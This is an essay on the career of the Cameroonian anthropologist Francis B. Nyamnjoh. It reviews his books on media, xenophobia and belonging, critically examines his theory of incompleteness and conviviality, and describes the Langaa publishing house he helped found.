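# Francis B. Nyamnjoh: career, books, publishing and writing on digital technology

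## Education, academic posts and honours

Francis Beng Nyamnjoh (born 14 December 1961) is a Cameroonian anthropologist and novelist. He has been Professor of Social Anthropology at the University of Cape Town, in South Africa, since August 2009. He has written on African media and democracy, on citizenship and xenophobia, and on belonging, by which he means acceptance as a member of a place or community, which legal citizenship alone does not secure. Two other ideas, incompleteness and conviviality, recur in his later work. He argues that people, things, institutions and bodies of knowledge are never finished or self-sufficient, and that this incompleteness is normal rather than a defect. He thinks people should therefore live and work together in conviviality, accepting that they depend on one another and not trying to win at others' expense.

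Readers interested in artificial intelligence are most likely to come across Nyamnjoh through the EthicsLab, a University of Cape Town group he co-directs, which studies the ethics of health research and new technologies. According to the university's *Ethics in Action* (2025), the group's members ask what an ethics built on relations between people would mean for AI, and how AI can spread without leaving behind or exploiting poor Africans. Nyamnjoh came to these questions through sociology, political anthropology and a doctorate on broadcasting.

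### Growing up between languages

In a curriculum vitae from about 2000, Nyamnjoh gives his birthplace as Lakabum, in Bum. Bum is a kingdom in the Grassfields, the highlands of western Cameroon, in the part of the country where schools and offices mainly use English. Cameroon has both English and French because Britain and France divided the colony after Germany lost it in the First World War, and in 1961 part of the British share joined the French share, which had become independent in 1960.

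He left Bum for secondary school at Sacred Heart College in Bamenda, the main town of the English-speaking north-west. Marist brothers from Scotland headed the school at the time, he recalled in Architects of Communication Scholarship's *Francis Nyamnjoh theorizing incompleteness, mobility, belonging, and conviviality from the Global South*, a podcast interview with the media scholar Herman Wasserman. The move took him into another kingdom, Mankon, whose language and customs he had to get used to. University was a bigger change, because the country's only one at the time was in the capital, Yaoundé, where most things happened in French and he also encountered Ewondo and other local languages.

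Nyamnjoh discussed these moves with Urmila Mohan, the founder of an online journal of material culture, in their *Convivial Scholarship in an Incomplete World* (2024). He called the moves exciting and said that the people he grew up among treated differences as possibilities to negotiate. He then argued more generally from the Grassfields. A king there may have many wives, so royal families are large, but only one son succeeds him. The other sons tend to leave, make something of themselves elsewhere and return to the palace, where the kingdom marks their achievements with rituals. On Nyamnjoh's account, every such journey extends the kingdom, and marriages between royal houses and trade over short and long distances had a similar effect. He concludes that people became cosmopolitan even by moving between neighbouring kingdoms, as others do by crossing national frontiers, and that scholars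 who look only at large-scale movements will miss this. He cites a proverb from the region, that one person's child is only in the womb. Once born, the child is there for the rest of the world to share.

Nyamnjoh was 62 when he gave this account, and he explained his youth through ideas he had become known for later, so he probably made the story neater than it was. His early record partly supports him. His master's dissertation was about Bum, and by 1998 he was working on regionalism in Cameroonian politics.

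### Degrees

Nyamnjoh earned a BA in sociology at the University of Yaoundé in 1984. He told Mohan that he had always tended to be "an outsider looking in", even where he was firmly an insider, and that sociology suited this tendency. He told Milton and Mano, for their book of interviews, *African Media and Communication* (2025), that the degree combined psychology, philosophy and sociology, and that anthropology counted as a branch of sociology. He completed an MA in political anthropology in 1985. The anthropologist Jean-Pierre Warnier supervised his dissertation, *Change in the Concept of Power Amongst the Bum*.

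Nyamnjoh turned to communication through a government scholarship. Cameroon had launched a national television service in 1985 and wanted researchers who could study the relationship between television and the wider society. He studied at the University of Leicester's Centre for Mass Communication Research, one of the first places in Britain to teach and research media studies, from 1986 until he graduated in July 1990. His supervisor was James Halloran, the centre's director and, from 1972 to 1990, president of the main international association of mass communication researchers. Nyamnjoh received a PhD in the sociology of communication for his thesis, *Broadcasting for Nation-building in Cameroon: Development and Constraints*.

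Nyamnjoh does not see studying communication as leaving anthropology. In his May 2018 conversation with Milton and Mano, he argued that anthropology is in many ways a form of communication, because nobody can study a culture or an identity without studying how people acquire it and pass it on. The media are one way of passing it on, and their content is largely cultural, so the two subjects fit together naturally. But he made this argument long after he went to Leicester, and the scholarship is a simpler explanation for why he studied there and not in an anthropology department.

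When Wasserman asked about mentors, Nyamnjoh preferred the term "conversation partners". He named Halloran, Peter Golding and other Leicester staff, the Cameroonian intellectuals Bernard Fonlon and Jean-Marc Ela, many African communication scholars, and his mother and aunts, whose stories he grew up hearing.

### Teaching in Cameroon and Botswana

He held his first teaching jobs before Leicester. In December 1985 the national institute for youth and sports in Yaoundé recruited him to teach sociology, and in the same academic year he held a junior teaching post, called monitor, in the university's sociology department.

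He returned to Cameroon after his doctorate. In April 1991 he carried out a study for UNICEF on what people in the Far North knew, thought and did about guinea worm, a parasite that a national campaign was trying to eradicate. From 1992 to 1999 he was a visiting lecturer at the Catholic University of Central Africa in Yaoundé, where he taught media and communication studies and research methods. According to Nyamnjoh, he and a colleague supervised fieldwork by 24 students on fishing communities in Limbe in 1995, 29 on abandoned children in Yaoundé in 1996, and 26 on urban poverty in 1998.

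Nyamnjoh's part-time work at the Catholic University overlapped with a permanent job at the University of Buea, in Cameroon's English-speaking south-west. From November 1993 to September 1999 he was a senior lecturer there and head of the Department of Sociology and Anthropology. Between 1993 and 1998 he also advised the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, on the training and ethics of Cameroonian journalists, and in 1996 he helped evaluate the country's journalism courses.

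He held two research fellowships in Europe during his Buea years. From October to December 1997 he was at St Antony's College, Oxford, working on politics, witchcraft and the occult in Cameroon. From July 1998 to 1 March 1999 he was at the African Studies Centre in Leiden, in the Netherlands, where he and the Dutch researcher Piet Konings jointly studied political change and regionalism in Cameroon. In 2024 he recalled the Dutch stay as lasting a year, but the eight months given in his early CV are more reliable because he wrote it soon afterwards.

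Nyamnjoh's move to southern Africa began with a visit in April and May 1999, when he lectured at the universities of Cape Town, Stellenbosch and the Western Cape as part of an exchange between two associations of anthropologists. On 25 June the University of the Western Cape offered him a professorship in anthropology and sociology. In September the Pan-African Association of Anthropologists elected him its secretary general. On 22 October he took up a post more junior than the one he had been offered, as senior lecturer in sociology at the University of Botswana in Gaborone.

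In Botswana he began comparing the country with Cameroon, studying chieftaincy and democracy in both with his colleague Onalenna Selolwane. He also returned to the subject of his doctorate in a paper with T. T. Fako about Botswana's long wait for its own television service.

### CODESRIA and Cape Town

In July 2003 Nyamnjoh left university teaching to become Head of Publications at CODESRIA, the Council for the Development of Social Science Research in Africa, in Dakar, Senegal. He told Mohan that about 90 per cent of what CODESRIA published was research that it had funded and that came from its own network. But scholars outside that network kept sending manuscripts. He took this as a sign of unmet demand, and it was one of the reasons he helped found the publishing house Langaa.

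The post put him in touch with scholars across the continent and gave him material. On visits to Côte d'Ivoire in these years, he picked up recordings of a television play about migrants in Europe and the relatives at home they entrusted with their building projects. He treated the play as ethnography, much as if he had interviewed people in a town or village, and based a 2015 book on it.

He stayed at CODESRIA until July 2009 and joined the University of Cape Town the next month as Professor of Social Anthropology. The department had appointed him an external examiner in June 2000. From January 2011 to December 2019 he also chaired the editorial board of the press of South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council, according to his University of Cape Town staff profile.

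He still held the Cape Town post in July 2026, when the staff menu on the University of Cape Town anthropology department's *Projects* page listed Professor Nyamnjoh among the academic staff. He also chairs the academic advisory board of HUMA, the university's Institute for Humanities in Africa, according to the university's *Francis Nyamnjoh* page.

### Prizes and fellowships

In Botswana, Nyamnjoh won the "Senior Arts Researcher of the Year" prize for 2003, the year he left for Dakar. In October 2012, the University of Cape Town gave him an excellence award for his contribution as a professor in its humanities faculty.

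In 2013 Nyamnjoh received the "African Hero" award from the African Students' Union at Ohio University, in the United States. The union gives the award each year to an African or a specialist on Africa who has contributed to the advancement of the continent and of people of African descent, according to Ohio University's *African Students’ Union presenting award to UN deputy secretary-general* (2022). Nelson Mandela was the first recipient, in 1993. Nyamnjoh's plaque cites his scholarship and teaching, and he said the award meant a lot to him because it came from students who had followed his work from a distance, the University of Cape Town reported in *Nyamnjoh is 2013's 'African Hero'*.

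Nyamnjoh won the Eko Prize for literature in 2014 for lifetime achievement in the arts, which relates more to his career as a novelist than to his academic one. In 2018 he won the Fage & Oliver Prize for a single scholarly book, *#RhodesMustFall: Nibbling at Resilient Colonialism in South Africa* (2016), which deals with student protest and belonging. The African Studies Association of the UK (ASAUK) awards this prize for an outstanding original work, published in the preceding two years, that also enlightens a wider public about African issues, according to ASAUK's *Winner of the 2020 Fage and Oliver Prize*. The prize carries some extra weight here because it is an outside judgement on a book published by Langaa, whose board Nyamnjoh chairs.

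Four academies have elected Nyamnjoh as a fellow. He joined the Cameroon Academy of Sciences in August 2011, the African Academy of Sciences in December 2014 and the Academy of Science of South Africa in 2016. On 18 July 2024 the British Academy (2024) announced 86 new fellows from the humanities and social sciences. Nyamnjoh was one of the 30 International Fellows, the category for scholars at universities outside the UK, and the only one of the 30 with a post at an African university.

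South Africa's National Research Foundation, which grades individual researchers, rated Nyamnjoh B2 from 2010, according to the African Academy of Sciences' *Nyamnjoh Francis B*, and later raised him to B1. Milton and Mano explain that a B1 rating goes to a leading international scholar whose recent work has considerable recognition abroad for its quality and impact.

In September 2021 the University of Cape Town's College of Fellows elected him in recognition of his research. The anthropologist Fiona Ross, in *Prof Francis Beng Nyamnjoh*, the citation with which she nominated him, singled out incompleteness and conviviality as original and important concepts. She is a colleague in his department and was writing in support of a candidate, so the praise needs some discounting. Her figures are more useful. As of 2021 she counted:

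- 10 monographs and 10 edited volumes
- 68 book chapters and 74 journal articles
- 8 novels, a book of poetry and a play

Google Scholar then showed more than 8,000 citations of Nyamnjoh's work and an h-index of 40, which means that 40 of his publications had at least 40 citations each. Ross warned that such indices do not fully measure scholarship in the humanities. When Milton and Mano asked Nyamnjoh about the impact of his work on xenophobia, he admitted to looking himself up on Google Scholar out of vanity and said the number of citations was "not much to go by".

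The citation counts also reflect little of the academic interest in his fiction. By 2021 at least two students had completed doctorates on it. One of these, at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, included a French translation of his novel *A Nose for Money*.

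## Books on media, citizenship and belonging

Most of Nyamnjoh's books are about who gets to belong somewhere and what happens to people who don't. He came to the subject through broadcasting. Cameroon's government controlled radio and television and expected them to help unite a country with two official languages and more than two hundred local ones. In his 1990 thesis, he examined how broadcasting had developed under that policy and what stood in its way.

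Nyamnjoh returned to the question in *Africa's Media, Democracy and the Politics of Belonging* (2005). In a review with the same title, Ochieng'-Odhiambo (2008) quotes his conclusion that the media manipulated people into accepting the state's idea of unity, and that this hindered integration. Nyamnjoh saw little difference between this manipulation and the colonial powers' use of radio and newspapers to contain nationalism.

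### The press and the home village

In the 2005 book, Nyamnjoh mainly examined whether the media helped African countries become democracies after about 1990, when many governments allowed opposition parties and private newspapers multiplied. He took examples from across the continent and devoted five chapters to Cameroon. In an earlier study of Cameroon, he had found two opposed camps, each sure that it alone represented the people. Most private papers backed the radical opposition and attributed everything the government did to selfishness and love of power, although in theory they should have informed citizens and mediated fairly between competing interests.

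The 2005 book gives several reasons for this. Officials withheld information, so journalists speculated. Governments kept repressive press laws. Low pay and insecure jobs made reporters easy to bribe. But Nyamnjoh's main explanation is that journalists are bound to be torn between liberal democracy and loyalty to their own communities. In *The Politics of Belonging*, a Pambazuka News essay that sets out the book's conclusion, he argued that most Africans are patriotic to their home village first and to their country second. Liberal democracy assumes an autonomous citizen with individual rights, whom journalists are supposed to serve impartially. But journalists also belong to communities that want recognition and expect their own people to help them get it.

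He therefore treats bad journalism partly as evidence against the liberal democratic model. He compares liberal democracy in Africa to a dress cut for a Barbie doll and forced onto a full-figured woman, after which people blame her body rather than the dressmaker. He wants a "domesticated" democracy that recognises communities as well as individuals, and already calls this a conviviality between the two. He also warns that dictators have used talk of African difference as cover for intolerance.

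The Cameroonian evidence does not settle the matter, because badly paid reporters who cannot get information and who work under repressive laws would probably produce a partisan press even in a country where nobody cared about their home village. The 2005 book also discusses Radio Mille Collines, the Rwandan station that incited violence against Tutsis. Kerr, in *Review of Africa's Media*, calls it the most terrifying example of media influence on community loyalties. The remedy of giving communities more political recognition could strengthen those loyalties.

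Nyamnjoh preferred to combine outside influences with the best of neglected African cultures rather than return to tradition. He rejected "Afriethics", another scholar's proposed code for journalists drawn from African values, as a romantic picture of a precolonial Africa frozen in time. For practical policy he relied on the media scholar Cecil Blake, who recommended that the media regulate themselves. Kerr thought this sensible but inadequate for such serious problems. Kerr found more promise in Nyamnjoh's chapter on rumour and political cartoons, which people without access to official media used to respond to the government. He wanted to know how these informal media might grow into alternatives to imported media.

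### Maids and employers in Gaborone

In Botswana, Nyamnjoh turned from studying people who feel like outsiders in their own country to studying immigrants. His book *Insiders & Outsiders* (2006) is about xenophobia in Botswana and South Africa. He wanted to explain why countries that welcome foreign money treat foreign workers so badly. South Africans and Batswana call African immigrants *makwerekwere*, an insulting word that implies stupidity and low morals.

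Nyamnjoh did his fieldwork on domestic servants in Gaborone, Botswana's capital. In *Domestic Service in Gaborone*, a review of the book, Hansen writes that Nyamnjoh interviewed 80 maids and employers himself, and research assistants surveyed 300 servants. Slightly more than half of the maids in the sample were Zimbabwean, and they ranked lowest. Employers preferred them because they accepted low wages and were easier to order about, but never trusted them. Labour rules did not protect them, and many put up with their employers' whims for fear of losing their jobs. The only organisation that campaigned for better conditions represented just the local maids. The maids ranked employers by pay and treatment, placing Europeans and North Americans highest and Indians and Chinese lowest. Some used petty theft to take what they thought they were owed.

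Nyamnjoh concluded that southern Africa needs a more flexible and inclusive citizenship, one that suits a world in which people move and that involves more than a passport. Mwesiga (2015), in *Insiders and Outsiders*, notes that other citizens often still see immigrants who become citizens as outsiders.

Hansen, who reviewed the book for CODESRIA's own review journal, was not convinced that the fieldwork could support this much. She wrote that the maids had become incidental by the final chapter. She learned little about their lives outside work, and the churches that were supposedly important to them got less than a page. She also noted that the book used newspaper articles where research was available. She asked what it meant that a foreign African man had done the interviews, which languages he had used, and whether he had worked with interpreters. Nyamnjoh reported the difficulties his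 assistants had getting into private homes, but not the difficulties he had himself.

These are serious criticisms, and the first is the most important. The interviews provide the best evidence for the claim that employers exploit foreign maids whom the law does not protect. Extending labour law to these women would address much of that exploitation without requiring anyone to rethink citizenship. Nyamnjoh's larger conclusion rests more on the contempt that foreigners face even when they have legal status, and the household study provides less evidence of this.

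His novels come closer to the individual lives that Hansen missed. In *The Anglophone Problem in Francis Nyamnjoh's Ethnographic Fiction*, Bomela Loombe (2024) examines eight of them, from *Mind Searching* (1991) to *Homeless Waters* (2011), and reads their imaginary country, Mimboland, as an allegory of Cameroon. Much of the fiction is about English-speaking Cameroonians, a minority who complain that the French-speaking majority shuts them out of power. Nyamnjoh and Piet Konings wrote about the same grievance in the 1990s. *Intimate Strangers* (2010) deals with the treatment of *makwerekwere*.

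### Rhodes as a foreigner

Nyamnjoh was teaching at the University of Cape Town in March 2015, when students began a campaign to remove the campus statue of Cecil Rhodes, the British mining magnate and imperialist. One student, Chumani Maxwele, threw human excrement at the statue to show white South Africans the conditions poor black people lived in. The university took the statue down the following month, and protests spread to other universities. Nyamnjoh published a book about the movement within about a year.

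In *#RhodesMustFall*, Nyamnjoh (2016) argues that Rhodes resembles a present-day *makwerekwere* because both moved, and that people who move always test the limits of citizenship. Rhodes arrived in southern Africa as a sickly seventeen-year-old without a degree, with an allowance from his father and £2,000 lent by an aunt. He made his fortune there, and in doing so turned the people he conquered into *makwerekwere* on their own soil. Many of the Africans whom South Africa now polices heavily arrive with better qualifications than he had. Nyamnjoh titled the book's conclusion "We Are All amakwerekwere".

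He supported the students' main complaint, arguing that African universities still treat local languages, histories and ways of knowing as backward. But according to Chigudu (2016), in *Book Review*, Nyamnjoh thought such movements risked a zero-sum mentality, in which each group can gain only if another loses. This could set black against white, the middle class against workers and South Africans against foreigners. He also discussed patriarchy and hostility to transgender people within the movement. He wanted South Africans to rework monuments into symbols of reconciliation that more of the country could accept.

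Chigudu, a scholar of African politics who had taken part in the related campaign at Oxford, recommended the book "without hesitation". His main complaint was that an anthropologist had written so little ethnography. He wanted to hear from participants about how they set their agenda and what they thought of their own movement. He also wanted more engagement with other scholars of the movement, such as Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni. The lack of ethnography matters especially for Nyamnjoh's warning about zero-sum thinking, because long interviews with the students would have been the best way to find out whether they thought in those terms.

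### What incompleteness means

By 2016 Nyamnjoh had a general theory of incompleteness, which described what journalists, employers and imperialists had in common. He uses "incomplete" to mean unable to exist or act alone, and always made up partly of what one has taken from others. He applies the idea to nature, the supernatural and social categories, so that no race, class, gender or generation is complete without the others, and Africa and the rest of the world are each incomplete without the other.

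Nyamnjoh (2021), in *Cecil John Rhodes*, an essay that returns to the 2016 book, gives the fullest short version of the argument. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Everyone and everything is incomplete. This is normal and is nothing to be ashamed of.
2. People who want to do something must therefore move about, meet others who are also incomplete, and draw on them. They also extend themselves with objects, including magical objects and technologies.
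3. Extensions work only partly and only some of the time. People seldom master them, and some extensions undo what earlier ones had achieved.
4. So nobody ever becomes complete, if being complete means being independent of others.
5. Some people pursue completeness anyway. Since they cannot do without others, they conquer them, and then deny owing them anything.
6. People who accept that they will always be incomplete can admit their debts, become humbler and live convivially.

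Nyamnjoh thinks that needing others is part of what a person is, and that there is no finished state for a person to fall short of. Incompleteness in this sense differs from imperfection, which means falling short of a standard that something better might meet. He does not always keep the two ideas separate. In a 2022 article in *Citizenship Studies*, he reasoned that no institution is perfect and that people should therefore embrace incompleteness, which makes incompleteness sound like imperfection.

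Nyamnjoh's idea of incompleteness has nothing to do with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931, despite the name. Gödel's first theorem covers consistent formal systems whose axioms can be listed by a mechanical procedure and which contain enough arithmetic. Any such system has statements that cannot be proved or disproved from its axioms. The second theorem says that no such system can prove its own consistency. These results are about formal proof, and they don't apply to every formal system. Elementary Euclidean geometry, for example, is complete in Gödel's sense. The two ideas are loosely alike in that adding a missing statement as a new axiom still leaves other statements undecided, much as people remain incomplete after each extension. But Nyamnjoh's claim is about dependence and has no exceptions, and Gödel's proofs don't support it.

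### The complete gentleman

Nyamnjoh's favourite illustration comes from *The Palm-Wine Drinkard* (1952), a novel by the Nigerian writer Amos Tutuola, who had six years of schooling and drew on Yoruba storytelling. The narrator is a rich drunkard who thinks he is independent because one man taps palm wine for him every day. The tapper falls from a tree and dies, and the narrator sets off to find him among the dead.

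On the way he reaches a town where a beautiful young woman has refused every suitor. A creature from the bush that is only a skull hears about her and decides to court her. As he travels, he hires body parts from their owners, along with fine clothes and a horse, and he arrives as "the complete gentleman". She follows him at once. He warns her several times that he is less than he appears, but she believes what she sees. On the way home he returns each part and pays its owner the agreed price, until only the skull is left.

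Nyamnjoh reads the skull as a gentleman because he knows he has borrowed his body parts and returns them. If he had kept them, he might have gone on living a lie. Nyamnjoh thinks Rhodes did keep what he had taken from others. Rhodes built himself up from other people's land and labour, and after his death admirers presented him as a self-made man. The comparison works well against that legend because it replaces a vague complaint that Rhodes was arrogant with a specific one, that he never gave back what he owed.

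The skull's story works less well as a lesson in living together, because knowing that he is incomplete does not make him convivial. In Tutuola's novel he is honest with his creditors but treats his bride abominably. The skulls hold her captive, and the Drinkard has to rescue her.

### Does conviviality follow?

The weak point in the theory is that everyone's dependence on others does not imply that everyone should treat others well. A Gaborone employer depends on her maid every day, yet Nyamnjoh's own interviews show how little kindness that may produce. Dependence can even be a reason for domination, because someone who badly needs another person's work has a motive to prevent that person from leaving.

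Nyamnjoh can reply that domination is futile, since nobody becomes complete by conquest. But few people who exploit others are trying to become complete in his sense. They want money, land or a clean house, and they often get what they want, as Rhodes did, who was extremely rich when he died.

Nyamnjoh's appeal to debt is better. If people owe what they are to others, then refusing to acknowledge it is dishonest and perhaps unjust. This adds a moral premise, that people ought to honour such debts, which does not follow from the fact that people are incomplete. Most people accept something like this premise, so adding it does little to weaken the argument. But it leaves open how much anyone owes, and to whom. Nyamnjoh says that people are indebted to other humans, ancestors, nature and supernatural forces, and that they may never repay it all, which is too general to settle what wage an employer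 should pay.

He also draws on *ubuntu*, the southern African ethic that people are human through other people. He compares social life to charging and discharging a battery, and says the energy one person gives another is not wasted as long as someone recharges the giver. But maids on low wages give a great deal and receive little back.

Nyamnjoh relies most on popular African thought for support. In *Drinking from the Cosmic Gourd*, a 2017 lecture based on his book about Tutuola, he argued that ordinary Africans already understand reality as incomplete and interconnected, and that scholars should learn from them. He treated Tutuola's novels as ethnographic accounts of that understanding. The work of one novelist, even one steeped in their stories, is thin evidence for what people across a continent believe. If they do believe it, conviviality is a living tradition, which is a good reason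 to take it seriously but doesn't prove that it is right.

In the same lecture he defined conviviality as recognising and providing for incompleteness. By that definition, accepting incompleteness is already most of conviviality, so the last step of the argument requires little more. But he also says conviviality involves tolerance, trust, equality, generosity and a preference for peace, none of which follows from the definition.

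*We Can Re-invent Ourselves and Our Future*, Osha's review of Nyamnjoh's published Frankfurt lectures, gives a more practical account of conviviality. Nyamnjoh has used palava sauce, a West African dish, to explain the idea, because people settle quarrels when they gather to eat it. Osha traces the related word "palaver" to dealings between Africans and European traders, in which Africans stayed on good terms with people who might enslave or kill them. He calls this a strategy of survival. The weaker side may therefore have much more reason to be convivial than the stronger side, and Nyamnjoh's theory does little to explain how to change that.

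Nyamnjoh is probably best read as recommending an attitude of humility, with incompleteness as a reason for it. His wording often supports this modest reading. He writes that recognising one's debts makes it easier to cultivate humility, and he accepts that people have always responded to their incompleteness in different ways, including violently. Read this way, the theory is a good answer to anyone who claims to be self-made, but it is a much less complete guide to what people owe each other.

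### Trump and the uses of hope

Nyamnjoh next applied the idea to the United States. In August and September 2016 he was writing about Tutuola at a research retreat in Bellagio, Italy, where American scholars were following the presidential election. In *Incompleteness*, Nyamnjoh (2022) recalls predicting that Donald Trump would win "without quite knowing why". He later told Osha, in *Francis B Nyamnjoh and the pleasant ironies of conviviality*, that he had begun to see similarities between Trump and Rhodes. He wrote *Incompleteness* largely while the pandemic kept him at home, drawing on news reports and published research, and he thanked the algorithms of Google and Amazon for showing him similar material.

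Nyamnjoh wanted to understand populism through citizenship. Populists claim to speak for "the people", so they must say who the people are. He argues that no country has a final answer, because citizenship is "unfinished and unfinishable". Exclusionary populists pretend to have one and treat some residents as the complete nation and others as intruders. He sees Trump as another complete gentleman who will not return what he borrowed. Nyamnjoh accepts that populism can also be inclusive, and he does not think returning to liberalism is the cure, since liberals also prize autonomy. In an admiring review on the publisher's website, the political scientist Pierre Englebert quotes Nyamnjoh's alternative: "a stronger sense of one's dependence on others, a form of humble community".

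This is a persuasive account of what exclusionary populists get wrong, but it has an obvious gap as an explanation of their success. If everyone is always incomplete, incompleteness cannot explain why Trump won in 2016 and a similar candidate did not win in 1996. The explanation has to include something that changed, such as wages, immigration or the media. Nic Cheeseman, who praises the book in a foreword for looking beyond economic decline and globalisation, gives an example in his own research with Miles Larmer. They found that populists in East and Southern Africa could unite urban and rural voters more easily where migration had given the two groups overlapping beliefs, and less easily where political competition had sharpened ethnic identities. Nyamnjoh does discuss changing conditions, and gives one of the book's three parts to the media, but those chapters explain the timing of populists'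 success better than incompleteness does.

In *Navigating Hope*, Nyamnjoh (2025) extends the theory to optimism. The 506-page book draws on the struggles of migrants, traditional practices and the resilience of communities. He asks how people can hope without deluding themselves or harming others. He uses the phrase "coloniality of optimism" for how unequal power has shaped who gets to be hopeful. Some people learn to despair of Africa, while others cling to hopes that hurt them. He proposes instead an "inclusive optimism", which people negotiate with one another and in which nobody flourishes at another's expense. This standard is attractive but very demanding. For example, a maid in Gaborone and her employer may both hope for a better life, but the employer's hopes may depend on keeping the maid's wages low.

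## Langaa and the case for convivial scholarship

Nyamnjoh began practising conviviality as a publisher, years before he worked out most of the theory. As head of publications at CODESRIA, he could publish few of the unsolicited manuscripts he kept receiving, because the council's own research filled nearly all of its list.

CODESRIA itself had begun partly in response to this kind of problem. In his 2022 lecture *Transforming African Scholarly Writing*, Nyamnjoh explained that African social scientists created the council in 1973 partly because northern journals rejected so much of their work. Thirty years after its founding, it was a leading African publisher in the social sciences, but scholars outside its networks still had few outlets.

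Chachage Seithy L. Chachage, a Tanzanian scholar who wrote most of his novels in Swahili, asked CODESRIA about publishing his creative work, but the council did not publish literature. According to Osha, this further encouraged Nyamnjoh, himself a novelist, to found a press that would publish both scholarship and fiction.

CODESRIA also had trouble finding readers. Nyamnjoh noticed that African scholars who applied to its workshops seldom cited its books, although its documentation service worked hard to make them available. He blamed poor distribution and a habit of ranking publications by where they came from. A new press could publish the manuscripts that had no publisher, but it would face the same two problems.

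### How the press works

The word "langaa" means a desire for knowledge. Mohan dates Langaa's founding to 2004, but 2005 is the better date. Ross says Nyamnjoh chaired its board from that year, and Langaa dates its editorial board to 2005. Nyamnjoh counts its publications from 2007, and the first titles seem to have included a new edition of his own novel *Mind Searching*, which Africultures, a French website on African culture, lists under that year.

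Print on demand, then a young technology, made the press affordable. A printer produces a copy only after someone orders it, so the publisher does not have to pay for a print run or store many unsold books. This is a big advantage in Cameroon. In *Centring Africana Voices in Contemporary Publishing*, a 2024 lecture, the anthropologist Fokwang complained that most printers there want an order of at least 500 copies, and that many so-called publishers charge authors thousands of dollars. Fokwang runs Spears Media Press, which grew out of an association in Bamenda. He put the average cost of producing a book at about $7,000 for fiction and up to $10,000 for academic work.

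Langaa keeps its costs down by using volunteers. Nyamnjoh told Stephanie Kitchen in a September 2017 interview that volunteers working from countries as far apart as Mali, India and New Zealand edit manuscripts, lay out pages, design covers and write grant applications. Founding members and research grants also support the press, which does not aim to make a profit.

Langaa has guesthouses in Bamenda and Buea, where it holds research and writing workshops. The Caine Prize, a leading award for African short stories, held its 2011 workshop at the Buea guesthouse. Langaa publishes mainly in English and French. Nyamnjoh and Toure, both board members, highlight a study of bicycle taxis and handcarts in Malawi, a French collection on rural women's struggle for land in Senegal, and a 32-page reflection on coffee by a Kenyan writer. The press has become less willing to take poetry because poetry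 is less popular than novels, short stories and scholarly books. It has done less for writers like Chachage who work in African languages, although it was one of eight publishers in African Books Collective's *Books in African Languages Catalogue 2024* (2024).

African Books Collective, which is based in Oxford, distributes Langaa's books. African publishers own the collective, and CODESRIA was one of its founders. By 2022 it was distributing more than 3,000 books from over 100 publishers. Langaa probably accounted for at least a sixth of those books, since it had published more than 500 titles by September 2017.

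Accounts from 2022 still put Langaa's total at "over 500" books, which must be well below the true figure if Osha was right that it was then publishing more than forty a year. In June 2026 African Books Collective's e-book shop showed 779 results for Langaa. Some of these may be duplicates, and some printed books may have no electronic edition, but the total suggests that the press continued to publish roughly thirty titles a year after 2017. It was still updating its website in the second half of 2025, when it added a tribute to the anthropologist Michael Rowlands, a founding member of the board who died that July.

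Langaa has been much less successful at getting books to readers in Africa. Around 2009 the literary scholar Joyce Ashuntantang told Dibussi Tande that Cameroonian bookshops did not stock Langaa's fifty or so titles, because the press printed them abroad. She expected Langaa to fix this soon. But in 2017 Nyamnjoh said that making the books available in Africa was still a challenge, and that solving it would take money for printing and some paid staff. In 2024 Fokwang described the same problem at his own press, whose orders African Books Collective had to ship from Britain. Print on demand lets a publisher in Bamenda supply a library in Michigan cheaply, but it helps local students much less. Nyamnjoh said in 2017 that many Langaa titles were in 800 to 1,000 libraries or more around the world, but most of those libraries are probably in richer countries.

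### Sharing what scholars know

Nyamnjoh told Mohan that his work with Langaa helped draw him to convivial scholarship, which crosses disciplines and treats people outside universities as partners in making knowledge. *Reimagining African scholarship* (Nyamnjoh, 2024) develops the idea at length. Nyamnjoh gave it as a keynote address at the University of the Free State in South Africa in August 2024, expanding on his 2022 lecture.

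He thinks universities teach scholars to hoard ideas and to treat a colleague's success as their own loss, a habit he calls "lone-ranger-ism". In the 2022 lecture he also complained that promotion committees at African universities count publishers outside Africa as "international" and those in Africa as "local", and that established professors hold back younger colleagues who have published locally. But Oxford University Press is a local publisher to a child growing up in Oxford. Cameroonian professors praise Langaa's books and then tell him they wish it had an American address. They remind him of a hospital patient in Cameroon who refused a local anaesthetic and insisted on an imported one.

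Nyamnjoh wants researchers to share drafts and contacts, read work produced near them, and use conferences to challenge colleagues who ignore it. He also wants them to talk to scholars in neighbouring disciplines, as he does at the EthicsLab with a specialist in biomedical ethics. He thinks they should quote the people they study at length and write accounts that those people could read and approve. He still expects them to support their claims with evidence, and he warns against sacrificing quality for relevance.

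Nyamnjoh's main example in the address is an imaginary student at the University of Bamenda who is content with local scholarship until a sibling abroad sends a call for papers for a conference in New York or Bloemfontein. The library has little on the subject. Some colleagues have been to such conferences and could explain how to apply and whom to read, but they may keep quiet because they fear the student will overtake them. Convivial colleagues would help, and the student, for their part, would go to the conference ready to learn as well as to hold their own.

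Nyamnjoh is right that sharing knowledge does not use it up, since a colleague who explains how to write an abstract can still write one. But conference places, travel grants and jobs are limited. If a department has money for one ticket to New York, a colleague who helps a rival may well lose the ticket. Much of the hoarding he condemns may therefore be a sensible response to scarcity, and appeals to generosity will not do much about it unless universities also change what they reward. He does see the need for more money, and suggests asking African billionaires and footballers to pay for research.

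Someone in the audience for the 2022 lecture asked whether conviviality can be one-sided, and whether people would abuse it if only one party practised it. Nyamnjoh replied that convivial scholarship does not ignore inequality, and he admitted that CODESRIA itself worked within a system of hierarchies that its own members often upheld. He invited critics to join the conversation. In that reply he did not say what the generous party should do when nobody reciprocates. Elsewhere in the discussion he gave young scholars more practical advice, which was to be careful about whom they show their work to, because some people steal ideas.

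He also distinguishes convivial scholarship from decoloniality, which he describes as mainly about dismantling colonial structures in knowledge. He thinks the two can work together, but that decolonisers can be too sure that their work is finished. He cites CODESRIA as evidence. It had done a great deal to establish African perspectives in social science, but in 1997 its own book *Engendering African Social Sciences* exposed how far men dominated that scholarship.

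### Who checks the books

Langaa says on its website that its editorial board is responsible for "rigorous peer review" of manuscripts before publication. Its *Author Questionnaire* (2024), which authors submit with their manuscripts, states only that the editorial team, led by the managing editor, will review their work, and that production normally takes about six months after editing. It does not mention outside referees. The press may well use them, but an author or a promotion committee cannot tell from these statements how many experts read a given book, or whether any were independent.

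The workload is another reason for doubt. Langaa averaged about fifty books a year in its first decade. If each had needed two expert readers, the press would have needed about a hundred unpaid reports a year. Nyamnjoh and Toure acknowledge that they balance the effort spent on a manuscript against the need to publish it promptly.

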